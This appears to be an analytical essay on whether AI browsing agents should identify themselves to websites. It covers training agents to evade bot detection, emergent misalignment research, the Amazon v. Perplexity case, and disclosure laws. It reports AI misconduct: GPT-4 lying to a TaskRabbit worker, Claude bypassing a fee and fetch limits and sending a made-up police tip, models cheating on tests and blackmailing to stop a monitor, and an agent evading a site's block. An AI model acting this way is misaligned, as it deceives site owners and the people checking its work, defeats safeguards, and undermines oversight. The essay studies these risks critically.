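An agent can sometimes get a simpler page without identifying itself. When Chen and colleagues' program called itself Chrome and asked for Markdown, a plain text format, only 0.3 percent of sites refused it. Recognition matters more when a site needs to offer agents different functions, such as a way to place an order without clicking through six screens.

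A fraud team that knew which sessions came from agents could look for odd behavior by comparing them with other agents rather than with human customers. For example, a customer's agent might fill in a payment form in two seconds, which would be suspicious for a human but is normal for an agent. The benefit is plausible, but it depends on most legitimate agents being identifiable, and criminals would still use agents that aren't.

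Advertisers and publishers would also get more accurate audience figures. *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (The Media Copilot, 2026) cites a Cloudflare count showing that bots of all kinds now produce more web traffic than people do. Suppose an advertiser pays $5 per thousand views for a million views, and agents account for 200,000 of them. The advertiser has spent $1,000 of its $5,000 on ads that no person saw. In Nitu and colleagues' experiment, agents never clicked the original banners at the side of the page in 120 runs of the subscription tasks.

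### Commitments from sites

Developers would take less of a risk by identifying their agents if sites made some promises in return:

- Publish the rules for agents, and give a reason when refusing one.
- Offer a customer's agent the same prices and terms as the customer.
- Let anyone see the pages made for agents, and label sponsored text on them.
- Don't use an agent's behavior to work out its model or to track its user across sites.

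Amazon's pop-up met part of the first commitment by telling customers that Amazon had refused the agent and under which rule. The second commitment would be the most valuable to shoppers, and outsiders could check it by comparing the prices shown to an agent and to an ordinary browser.

Such checks work only if the site doesn't recognize the auditor, as in the ProPublica and Airbnb tests described earlier. Chen and colleagues could measure how sites treat agents only because their program sometimes identified itself as Chrome. A disclosure rule would therefore need an exception for auditors, or auditors would have to hire people to look at the pages.

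A few companies could carry out some of these commitments across much of the web. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for about half of the sites in Chen and colleagues' sample and account for three quarters of the refusals. They could require a site to publish its policy before turning on a rule against agents, and they could send a readable explanation with each refusal.

None of the four commitments requires a shop to admit agents. Amazon is unlikely to promise to admit them while it is negotiating over what access is worth. Promising not to deceive the agents it does admit would be a much smaller concession, and would remove one reason for agents to disguise themselves.

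Criminals won't keep any of these promises, so agents need their own defenses whether or not they carry a signature. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search services also fetch each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. In the simplest version, a shopping agent would show the user the checkout page and its price before paying.

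## Whether training agents to pass as human teaches deception

Some developers will disguise their agents as humans no matter what websites promise. They could do most of this in the harness instead of training the model to look human. The worry about training is that a model rewarded for misleading websites might become more willing to mislead people.

### Where human-like behavior could come from

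In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish building human habits into a phone agent's model from adding them with a wrapper, a program that alters the agent's actions before the phone receives them. They tested only wrappers. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) likewise leaves human-like input to the harness, so the model needs no information about it.

A developer could put the same habits into the model in at least three ways.

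A developer can train an agent by recording people at work and having the model learn to predict each person's next action. The model picks up their scrolling and hesitation along with their skill. The training doesn't involve a bot detector, so it doesn't reward the model for fooling one. But the model may also copy actions that are honest only when a person does them, such as ticking a box labeled "I'm not a robot". The developer would have to remove such steps from the recordings.

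Training an agent on websites that block bots can teach it to look human, even if nobody asked for that. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Suppose an agent can complete 90 percent of its purchases when nothing stops it, and a shop's bot check stops 80 percent of visits that look automated and 10 percent of visits that look human. The agent then succeeds 18 percent of the time when it behaves like a machine and 81 percent when it behaves like a human. Training will strongly favor looking human, and the developer may not notice why the scores went up.

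**Rewarding the agent for escaping detection.** Zhu and colleagues write this into their definition of the agent's goal. In simplified form, the agent tries to minimize

F − λS

where F is the number of steps at which a detector flags the agent, S is its success at the task, and λ sets how much success counts. If λ is 2, an agent that finishes the task but gets flagged three times scores 1. An agent that fails without being noticed scores 0, which is better. A developer who wanted a useful product would choose a larger λ, but the agent would still gain by fooling the detector.

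| Source of the behavior | What training rewards | Is misleading the site part of the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Nothing about appearance | No |
| Recordings of people | Doing what a person did next | No |
| Practice on guarded sites | Finishing the task | Yes, whenever the check blocks agents |
| Reward for escaping detection | Being classified as human | Yes, always |

Zhu and colleagues want future models to learn human-like movement directly, partly because wrappers can disrupt the agent's work. In one test, success on trip-planning tasks fell from 75 to 15 percent when a wrapper filled the agent's long pauses with meaningless gestures. The gestures often changed the screen without the agent's knowledge, so its plan no longer matched what was there.

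They also expect detectors to rely less on how a finger moves and more on signs of curiosity, distraction and indecision. A wrapper can make a straight swipe curve, but it would be hard to build one that convincingly imitates a person hesitating between two flights. If detection changes in this way, developers who want to disguise their agents will have much more reason to train the model itself.

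### How the habit might spread

Fooling a bot check and lying to a person both involve passing off something false as true, and a developer can't easily confine what a model learns to one kind of check. The model might learn only to browse slowly on shopping sites, which would do little harm. But it might learn to give whatever answer will pass whenever someone checks what it is or what it did, including when a user asks it questions or the developer tests its safety.

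Training agents to pass as human is more likely to teach deception when the harness controls pointer movement and typing speed, as it usually does. Practice on sites that try to block bots would then mainly teach the model whether to tick a box confirming it is human, how to answer when asked if it is human, and whether to look for a way around a block. Those choices are much closer to lying than moving a pointer along a curved path is.

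A harness that already gets past the check removes this pressure, because the model can finish its tasks without learning anything about checks. The harness still misleads the website, but the model doesn't practice doing so.

### What narrow training does to other behavior

The best-known evidence that training a model in one bad behavior can lead to others comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

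The team also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with users who requested it for a security class. That model showed no such change. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for the behavior as well as the behavior itself, and the same may be true for pointer movements.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. The training also lowered its score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction they had associated with honesty in the original model. This raised the MASK score to as much as 79.4 percent, but more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned.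 Honesty may therefore be easier to restore than other aspects of a model's behavior.

Getting past a bot check is more like reward hacking, in which a model satisfies an automatic test without doing the work. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. Runs that learned to cheat ended up doing so almost every time.

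Those models also behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that monitors it. In another, it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that never learned to cheat did not become more misaligned.

Jose and Stastny tried two remedies:

- **Permission during training.** They added a line to the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to.
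- **Persuasion beforehand.** They first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model endorsed this view when asked. After learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

The first remedy could be adapted for agents by telling the model during training that the site's owner has agreed to the test. This may not be reliable, since Jose and Stastny cite another team's replication, which found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

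The failure of the second should caution developers who hope to solve the problem with explanations. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad character. Much of what people have written about evading bot detection concerns spam and fraud, so a model trained to evade it may draw conclusions about itself that company documents won't correct.

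It would also be hard to tell whether the habit had spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem until something in the context triggers it. An agent might lie in a browser but answer honestly in a chat window, where developers usually test honesty.

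There are good reasons to doubt that training an agent to buy socks with a human-like pointer would have effects this large. Insecure code and bad financial advice can hurt the user, while the shopping agent does what its user wants with its developer's approval. That is closer to writing insecure code for a security class than to secretly putting flaws in a user's code. The experiments also used training data full of bad behavior, whereas bot checks might be a small part of an agent's training. But the shop hasn't approved the disguise, and rewarding the agent for escaping detection puts it in conflict with the shop on every task. The risk seems real when agents are rewarded for escaping detection, smaller when they occasionally practice on sites with bot checks, and slight when they learn by copying recordings of people.

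### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training a model to imitate human input makes it less honest. Zhu and colleagues measured how often detectors caught their agents and how often the agents finished their tasks, but not honesty, and there was little reason to expect wrappers to change it.

A direct test would start with one model and train copies of it on the same shopping and booking tasks, on websites built for the experiment. The model would need a menu of actions that let it control timing and movement. The copies would differ only in how they were trained:

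| Group | Training |
|---|---|
| A | No bot check |
| B | A bot check, with a harness that gets past it |
| C | Recordings of people, with no bot check |
| D | A bot check that ends the task if the agent fails it |
| E | A reward for being classified as human |
| F | The same reward, with a prompt saying the site's owner has agreed |

The researchers would then test honesty away from those sites. They could ask each model whether it is an AI, give it a task it can't complete to see whether it admits failure, and run MASK. They should repeat some of these tests inside a browser, in case any dishonesty appears only there.

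Comparing C with E would be the most informative. If both groups moved the pointer equally well but only E lied more, the cause would be the reward for fooling a detector, not the human-like movement. If F lied no more than C, permission would be a workable safeguard.

Researchers would need about 600 independent answers per group to have the usual 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 2 percent rate of denying being an AI from a 5 percent rate. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because results vary between runs. Jose and Stastny used four or five runs for each condition. A large AI company could do all of this, and a company that plans to reward agents for escaping detection should run the experiment first.

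### Rules about claiming to be human

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows a business to give Claude another name and personality, but does not allow Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It also directs Claude not to create false impressions of itself in a user's mind, including through its actions.

These rules were written mainly for conversations, and a shop's script that scores mouse movements differs from a user sincerely asking whether Claude is an AI. But the shop's owner installed the script to find out the same thing. A developer who forbids a model to deny being an AI in words, then rewards it for imitating human mouse movements, is giving it conflicting training.

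OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a captcha. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had told to reason aloud, decided to invent an excuse and said it had a vision impairment. This was an early model in a staged test, but it shows how checking whether a visitor is human can lead a model to lie. The model also falsely claimed to be one of the people whom captchas do shut out.

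OpenAI took a more careful approach when it launched its browser agent Operator in January 2025. The company said it had trained Operator to hand control to the user for captchas, logins and payment details. The user can then truthfully complete the captcha as a human. This kind of training also rewards the agent for stopping at a check, which works against the deception it might learn from practicing on sites that try to block bots. However, the user has to be available to take over.

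### Workarounds without a reward for disguise

Models can learn to get around obstacles even when nobody rewards them for looking human. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of conduct on real websites and systems:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
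- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own page-fetching tool

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying and sent a police department a tip it had made up. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch such behavior reliably.

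The fee and the fetching limit are the most relevant to bot checks, because in both cases Claude, without being asked, got around something that blocked its task. The false tip is closer to deception, because a real organization received invented information. None of the four categories involves imitating human input. The report also gives no rates, so it can't show how often an ordinary shopping agent would behave this way. It does show that a developer can't assume an agent will stop at a barrier just because nobody told it to continue.

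More serious conduct appeared in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday browsing.

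Anthropic's assessment of other incidents in cybersecurity tests offers some evidence against the idea that such conduct spreads into deception. According to Anthropic, Claude kept to its assigned exercises and never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. The model was reckless but not secretive, and rewarding it for escaping detection would give it a reason to hide what it does.

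Developers can at least avoid rewarding agents for getting around bot checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar tool could end a training task whenever an agent met a bot check and leave that attempt out of the score, so the agent would be neither rewarded for getting past the check nor penalized for stopping.

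### Whether a smooth pointer is a lie

Defenders of human-like input can reply that moving a pointer smoothly asserts nothing. A person who does it isn't claiming to be human, and the site's operators never asked. Defenders can also argue that mouse movements are like the prose of language models, which learned to write from human text. Few people call that prose deceptive just because it reads like a person's.

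The reply is right about lying, which normally requires a statement, but a person can deceive without making one. Kant gives the example of a man who deceives onlookers by packing his bags only so that they will think he is leaving on a journey.

So it matters why the agent moves as it does. If a menu opens only when the pointer hovers over it, hovering misleads nobody. If the model learned to move the pointer in a wandering path from recordings, it may be imitating them without intending to deceive anyone. But if the path curves only so that a detector will classify the agent as a person, its purpose is to deceive the site's owner, who relies on the detector and would wrongly believe that the visitor is human.

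The reply also fails when a site asks whether visitors are human or using AI. An agent makes a statement when it ticks "I'm not a robot" or accepts a survey's condition that participants answer without AI. The reply fails again if the model writes in its reasoning that it will slow down so the shop takes it for a human customer. The model is then deceiving the shop, even if each movement in the log looks innocent.

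Some deception is justified. The auditors discussed earlier used deception, but they have a good defense because its purpose outweighs the harm. A developer who wants agents to pass as human on a shop's website needs the same kind of defense.

Human-like movement needs no such defense if the agent signs its requests and leaves the "I'm not a robot" box to its user.

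## What the law asks of an agent that does not identify itself

Misleading a shop about who is visiting can be wrong without being illegal. The leading American case is Amazon's suit against Perplexity. Amazon complained largely about disguise, but the appeals court decided the case on the question of who visits a website when a customer sends an agent.

### From a warning to a lawsuit

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, the letter Amazon's lawyer sent before the suit, Kaba (2025) says that Perplexity agreed in late 2024, before Comet existed, to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the companies settled on terms. When Perplexity refused in August 2025 to make Comet's Assistant identify itself, Amazon built a block. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

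Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon's block, and no court has yet settled the question.

Amazon raised the matter twice more in September with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. According to the complaint, he "did not deny" that the agent was entering the store without identifying itself (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On October 2, Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. Amazon sued in November, arguing that a trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

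Amazon relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets a company sue. For the claim Amazon made, the company must show five things:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorization, or went beyond it.
3. The defendant obtained information that way.
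4. The information came from a protected computer, which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet.
5. The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Neither law mentions disguise. Educated Guesswork separates three objections in Amazon's complaint: Comet's security flaws endanger users, Comet deprives them of Amazon's personalized shopping, and Comet presents itself as Chrome. Only the third is about identification, and Amazon had to argue it under a law about breaking into computers.

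### The March injunction

Amazon initially succeeded. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes that once a site has prohibited an agent, the agent's continued access may be illegal even with the user's permission.

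The judge followed a 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a service that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and it had promotional messages sent through Facebook with the consent of Power's users. Power carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held it liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a platform could revoke an outside company's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords.

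Comet's failure to identify itself also helped Amazon prove its losses. The judge counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent on tools to block Comet and detect it in the future, and found that this work had cost far more than $5,000. Amazon would presumably have spent less on detection if Comet had identified itself.

The ban never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Judge Chesney, who had called the case close at the hearing, gave Perplexity a week to seek help from the appeals court, and that the appeals court then put the order on hold.

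### Whose visit it is

On August 4, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (Smith, 2026), Judge Milan Smith reasoned that "whoever" in the CFAA refers to people and organizations. The Assistant is neither, so he concluded that it can't be the one who accesses Amazon. He treated it as a tool and considered who uses it to access the site.

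The Supreme Court has said that accessing a computer means entering it. Perplexity's servers guide the Assistant, but only the customer's computer contacts Amazon's servers. So the panel concluded that the customer, with the Assistant's help, enters Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity does not. The California claim failed for the same reason.

Amazon argued that an agent differs from an ordinary browser because it acts on its own, directed by Perplexity's servers. It cited Perplexity's own description of the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". The panel accepted that the Assistant does more than passively collect data. But it noted that the court in *Power Ventures* assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether that access was authorized, so the case didn't settle who accesses a site through an agent.

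The rule that courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor also counted against Amazon. In addition, Amazon's reading of the law could have made its own customers criminals. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, a shopper who used the Assistant to buy something there might be guilty of helping. The panel thought it unlikely that Congress intended that.

The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered this harm too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Prompt injection is still a risk, but a site that wants a court to keep agents out will need evidence of danger to its own customers.

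McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort" and welcomed the reversal. But the reversal is narrower than it may look. The panel said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and it left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers.

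### Agents that run in the cloud

The ruling depends on where the browser runs, which a customer may hardly notice. ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Muse run on their developers' servers, so the machine that contacts the shop belongs to the developer.

| Where the agent's browser runs | Whose machine contacts the shop | What the ruling implies |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's computer, as with Comet | The customer's | The customer accesses the shop |
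| The developer's servers | The developer's | Undecided, and closer to *Power Ventures* |
| A browser rented from another company | The rental company's | Undecided |

A court could still treat the customer as the visitor in all three cases, reasoning that the customer chose the task and everything else is equipment. But the panel relied heavily on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, and when a developer runs its agent in the cloud, its servers do contact the website's.

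### Whether the disguise mattered

The opinion describes Perplexity's refusal to send an identifying user-agent string as the core of the dispute, but on these facts Perplexity would have won even if Comet hadn't sent Chrome's string. Disguise bears mainly on whether a visitor has authorization, and the panel never reached that question because it had already decided that Perplexity wasn't the visitor.

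Disguise could matter more for an agent that runs in the cloud. If the developer counts as the visitor, *Power Ventures* applies more directly, and the court in that case warned that "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse a company whose permission a site has revoked. But the wrong in that case was continuing after a refusal, so an agent that signed every request and ignored the same refusal would be in much the same legal position. The disguise would mostly be evidence that the developer knew it was unwelcome, and would add to what the site spent on finding the agent.

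This gives developers an awkward incentive not to identify their agents. A site can easily refuse an agent it recognizes, and the developer's legal risk comes from that refusal. A developer whose agent goes unnoticed may never be refused.

### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel should have deferred to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and that the ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

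On September 21, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the Ninth Circuit panel limited its ruling to the facts before it.

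The panel said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Kaba's letter, Amazon's Conditions of Use include Agent Terms that require AI agents to operate transparently in the store.

It is less clear whom Amazon could hold to its terms. Its customers have accepted them, so a customer who sends a disguised agent may be in breach. Amazon could close that customer's account, but it would probably rather not sue its customers. Perplexity can say that it isn't a party to its users' agreements with Amazon. Amazon would then have to show that Perplexity accepted the terms itself, or that it wrongfully induced customers to break them. The second claim is a tort, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract between the two sides, and the panel expressly declined to say whether Perplexity could escape tort claims.

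Trespass is another possible tort claim, but California's courts require some harm to the computer system or its operation. One customer's agent puts no more load on Amazon's servers than the customer would. A developer with millions of users might be in a weaker position.

The contract claims also better fit the original grievance, which was about disguise. A court can decide directly whether Comet complied with a term that requires agents to identify themselves.

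### Laws that require disclosure

Several laws require a machine to identify itself as one, but nearly all of them were written for businesses whose chatbots talk to customers. With a shopping agent, the customer sends the machine and the business has to deal with it.

| Rule | Who has a right to know | Does a website's operator count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Natural persons who interact directly with an AI system | Not as a company, though its staff may |
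| California's bot law | Anyone a bot deceives to promote a sale or sway a vote | Yes, since companies count as persons |
| California's companion chatbot law | People who might take the chatbot for a human | No |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | Individuals who ask a business during a consumer transaction | No |
| Amazon's Conditions of Use | Amazon | Yes |

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies from August 2, 2026. Under its first paragraph, developers of AI systems intended to interact directly with natural persons (human beings, not companies) must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

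An agent that buys socks by clicking through a shop's pages interacts with the shop's software, not directly with a person, even if the owner reads the log the next day. It does interact directly with a person if it asks the seller a question in a chat window or argues with someone in a forum. The developer might still say that it intended the agent to interact with its user, and that contact with other people was incidental. That defense seems weak for a product advertised as able to write to people.

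The second paragraph of Article 50 requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, with exceptions such as tools that only help with standard editing. A forum reply written by an agent could need a mark, but the keystrokes that enter it are not one of these types of content. The extra time that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 for systems already on the market applied only to this marking rule.

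In September 2025, the Commission began consulting on guidelines for Article 50 and on a code of practice. The code covers marking and labeling generated content, so it is little help to a developer deciding how an agent should move the pointer.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, comes closer to protecting websites. It forbids using a bot to communicate or interact online with another person in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The law counts corporations as persons, so Amazon could in principle be the person deceived. Anyone who clearly discloses that the visitor is a bot is not liable under the law.

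But the law has two more conditions, and an ordinary shopping agent probably meets neither. First, the account must be automated, with a person performing almost none of its actions. A customer who usually shops by hand and sometimes sends an agent doesn't have such an account. Second, the purpose must be to deceive someone about the content of a communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An agent's order for socks at the listed price contains nothing false. The law would apply much more naturally to an agent that posts fake reviews through its own account, whether or not it types like a person.

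**Other American states.** Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the individual clearly asks. Maine passed a law in 2025 against chatbots that mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice where a reasonable person would be misled in the same way. All three laws protect people talking to machines, so a shop can't use them to make a customer's agent identify itself, even by asking.

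### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a different part of the problem. Its standards are generally voluntary for private companies, but government contracts and industry practice often effectively require them.

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The paper covers how an organization should identify an agent, decide what it may do, and keep a record that connects its actions to whoever authorized them. It also discusses existing tools such as OAuth. That month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards that includes security and identity.

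The concept paper's examples are agents working inside organizations, where one employer controls the agents and many of the systems they use. The employer can issue each agent a credential and refuse agents without one. A public shop can't do that with strangers' agents, so this work would need considerable extension before it could settle any of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Still, it suggests identifying agents by credentials rather than behavior. If lawmakers later require agents to identify themselves and want a standard to cite, they will find one for signatures more easily than one for pointer movements.

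### Rules on human-like input

None of these laws or standards specifies whether an agent must click and type like a person or like a machine. The Amazon case was about a line of text in a header, and the Ninth Circuit's opinion doesn't discuss how the Assistant moves the pointer.

Some American laws could nevertheless forbid human-like input meant to get past a particular kind of barrier. The clearest example is the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which covers public events at venues for more than 200 people. It prohibits circumventing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or to protect the order in which people buy. If a seller checks mouse movements to keep bots out of a concert queue, a developer who curves an agent's pointer path to get past that check could be breaking the law, even if the agent's user wants only two tickets.

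Copyright law may do something similar. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, the scraping company that advertised its ability to mimic human behavior, under this law. Google argues that a bot check guards the copyrighted material behind it, so fooling the check is like breaking a digital lock. But many bot checks protect pages anyone can read for free, and a court might doubt that such a check controls access to the work rather than managing traffic.

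Both laws prohibit defeating a control, but neither prohibits the movement itself. An agent doesn't circumvent a control by hovering to open a menu, but it may well do so by adding an artificial tremor to pass a ticket seller's check.

A site's terms can go further than any of these statutes. A shop could ban simulated human movement in its terms, though a breach would be hard to prove if the simulation were good. Amazon's demand for transparency is easier to satisfy and to check. An agent could meet it by naming itself in every request, however its pointer moved. An agent that sent an ordinary Chrome user-agent string could still be in breach, even if its clicks were obviously mechanical. Disability law may limit how strictly a shop can apply such a clause to a customer who relies on an agent.

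## Why developers may break a disclosure norm

Amazon can demand that agents identify themselves in its own store, but no current law requires ordinary shopping agents to do so across the web. For now, a general rule would have to be a norm, which developers follow because they expect others to and because breaking it would hurt them in some way. Such a norm might benefit all developers, but any one of them might gain more by breaking it while the others follow it.

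### The choice for one developer

Suppose completing a task on a website is worth 1 to an agent's developer. If the agent declares itself, the site blocks it with probability b, in which case the developer gets nothing. If the agent hides, meaning only that it doesn't identify itself, the site catches it with probability d. The task then fails, and the developer also incurs a penalty c, such as a fine or a closed account. A penalty of 1 equals the value of one completed task.

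On average, the developer gets:

declaring: 1 − b

hiding: (1 − d) − dc = 1 − d(1 + c)

Hiding therefore pays when b > d(1 + c).

| Situation | Declaring | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Sites block 40% of declared agents and catch 20% of hidden ones, with no penalty | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The same, with a penalty of 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same, with a penalty of 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No penalty, but sites catch 40% of hidden agents | 0.6 | 0.6 |
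| No penalty, but sites catch 90% of hidden agents | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| No penalty, but sites block only 20% of declared agents | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Starting from the first row, declaring becomes the better choice if the penalty rises above 1, if sites catch more than 40 percent of hidden agents, or if they block fewer than 20 percent of declared ones.

These changes burden different people. To catch more agents, a site usually has to challenge more human visitors. A penalty requires someone to find out who built the agent, and a site can stop an agent without learning that. If investigators could identify the developer in only half of the cases, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Blocking fewer declared agents requires no investigation, and its only drawback is whatever the site loses by serving them.

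The probabilities also vary from site to site. In the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, sites blocked Anthropic's real page fetcher on only 2 percent of the pages. At that rate, a developer gains nothing by hiding from a site that catches even 5 percent of hidden agents. Developers are most tempted to hide from sites that refuse nearly all agents, including some that users care about most, such as Amazon.

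### Declaring first and hiding later

A developer can also combine the two policies by having the agent declare itself first and try again without identification if the site refuses it. With the starting numbers and no penalty, the first attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the second succeeds in 80 percent of the remaining cases. The average is 0.92, which is higher than with either policy alone.

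Hiding an agent after a site has refused it is harder to deter, because the developer has nothing left to lose on that task. A second, hidden attempt is worth making unless d(1 + c) is more than 1. If sites catch 20 percent of hidden agents (d = 0.2), the penalty c has to exceed 4. Developers face the same choice from the start at a site that refuses every declared agent. To detect these second attempts, sites could watch for an unidentified visitor that requests the same page moments after a refusal.

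According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare accused Perplexity in August 2025 of fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Cloudflare documented that the programs fetching these pages didn't give Perplexity's name and kept changing networks.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Perplexity's defense that assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for a user. That is an argument for fetching the page even though the site has disallowed Perplexity's crawler, but it doesn't explain why the program would stop identifying itself as Perplexity's. If Cloudflare's account is right, Perplexity had a public name for its crawler and didn't use it where the name was a disadvantage.

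### Two developers

One developer's choice also affects how sites treat the others. Suppose two companies, A and B, supply all the agents on the web, and there is no penalty for hiding.

- If both declare, sites know whom they are dealing with and block 20 percent of agents.
- If one hides, sites have trouble with agents they can't name and tighten their rules. The rules mostly affect the company that still declares, and sites now block 40 percent of its agents. They catch only 10 percent of the hidden ones.
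- If both hide, sites invest in detection and catch 30 percent.

| | B declares | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| A declares | A gets 0.8, B gets 0.8 | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.9 |
| A hides | A gets 0.9, B gets 0.6 | A gets 0.7, B gets 0.7 |

Whatever B does, A gets 0.1 more by hiding, and the same is true for B. So both hide and get 0.7 each, although each would get 0.8 if both declared. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 1 for hiding would solve it, because a developer who hid while the other declared would then get less than 0.8.

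The result depends on how well sites treat agents when everybody declares. If sites blocked only 5 percent in that case, each company would get 0.95 and neither would gain by being the first to hide. Each would still hide if it expected the other to, so the companies would need some assurance that the other would declare, but no penalty for hiding.

Real companies also make this choice repeatedly, which gives them a reason to keep disclosing. Suppose the table shows monthly results, and A values each month's result at 90 percent of the previous month's. If A starts to hide, it gains 0.1 a month until B notices and hides too. After that, A loses 0.1 a month compared with when both disclosed. Hiding therefore leaves A better off only if B takes seven months or more to notice. B may well be that slow, since it would see sites refusing its own agents more often without knowing why.

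### What 30 products do

Staufer and colleagues recorded how the developers of 30 widely used agents described their products' conduct on the web. The categories in this table overlap:

| Practice | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| No clear statement about robots.txt, captchas or methods of web access | 16 |
| A published, stable user-agent string and address range | 7 |
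| A Chrome-like user-agent string and a home or local internet address | 6 |
| Signed requests | 1 |

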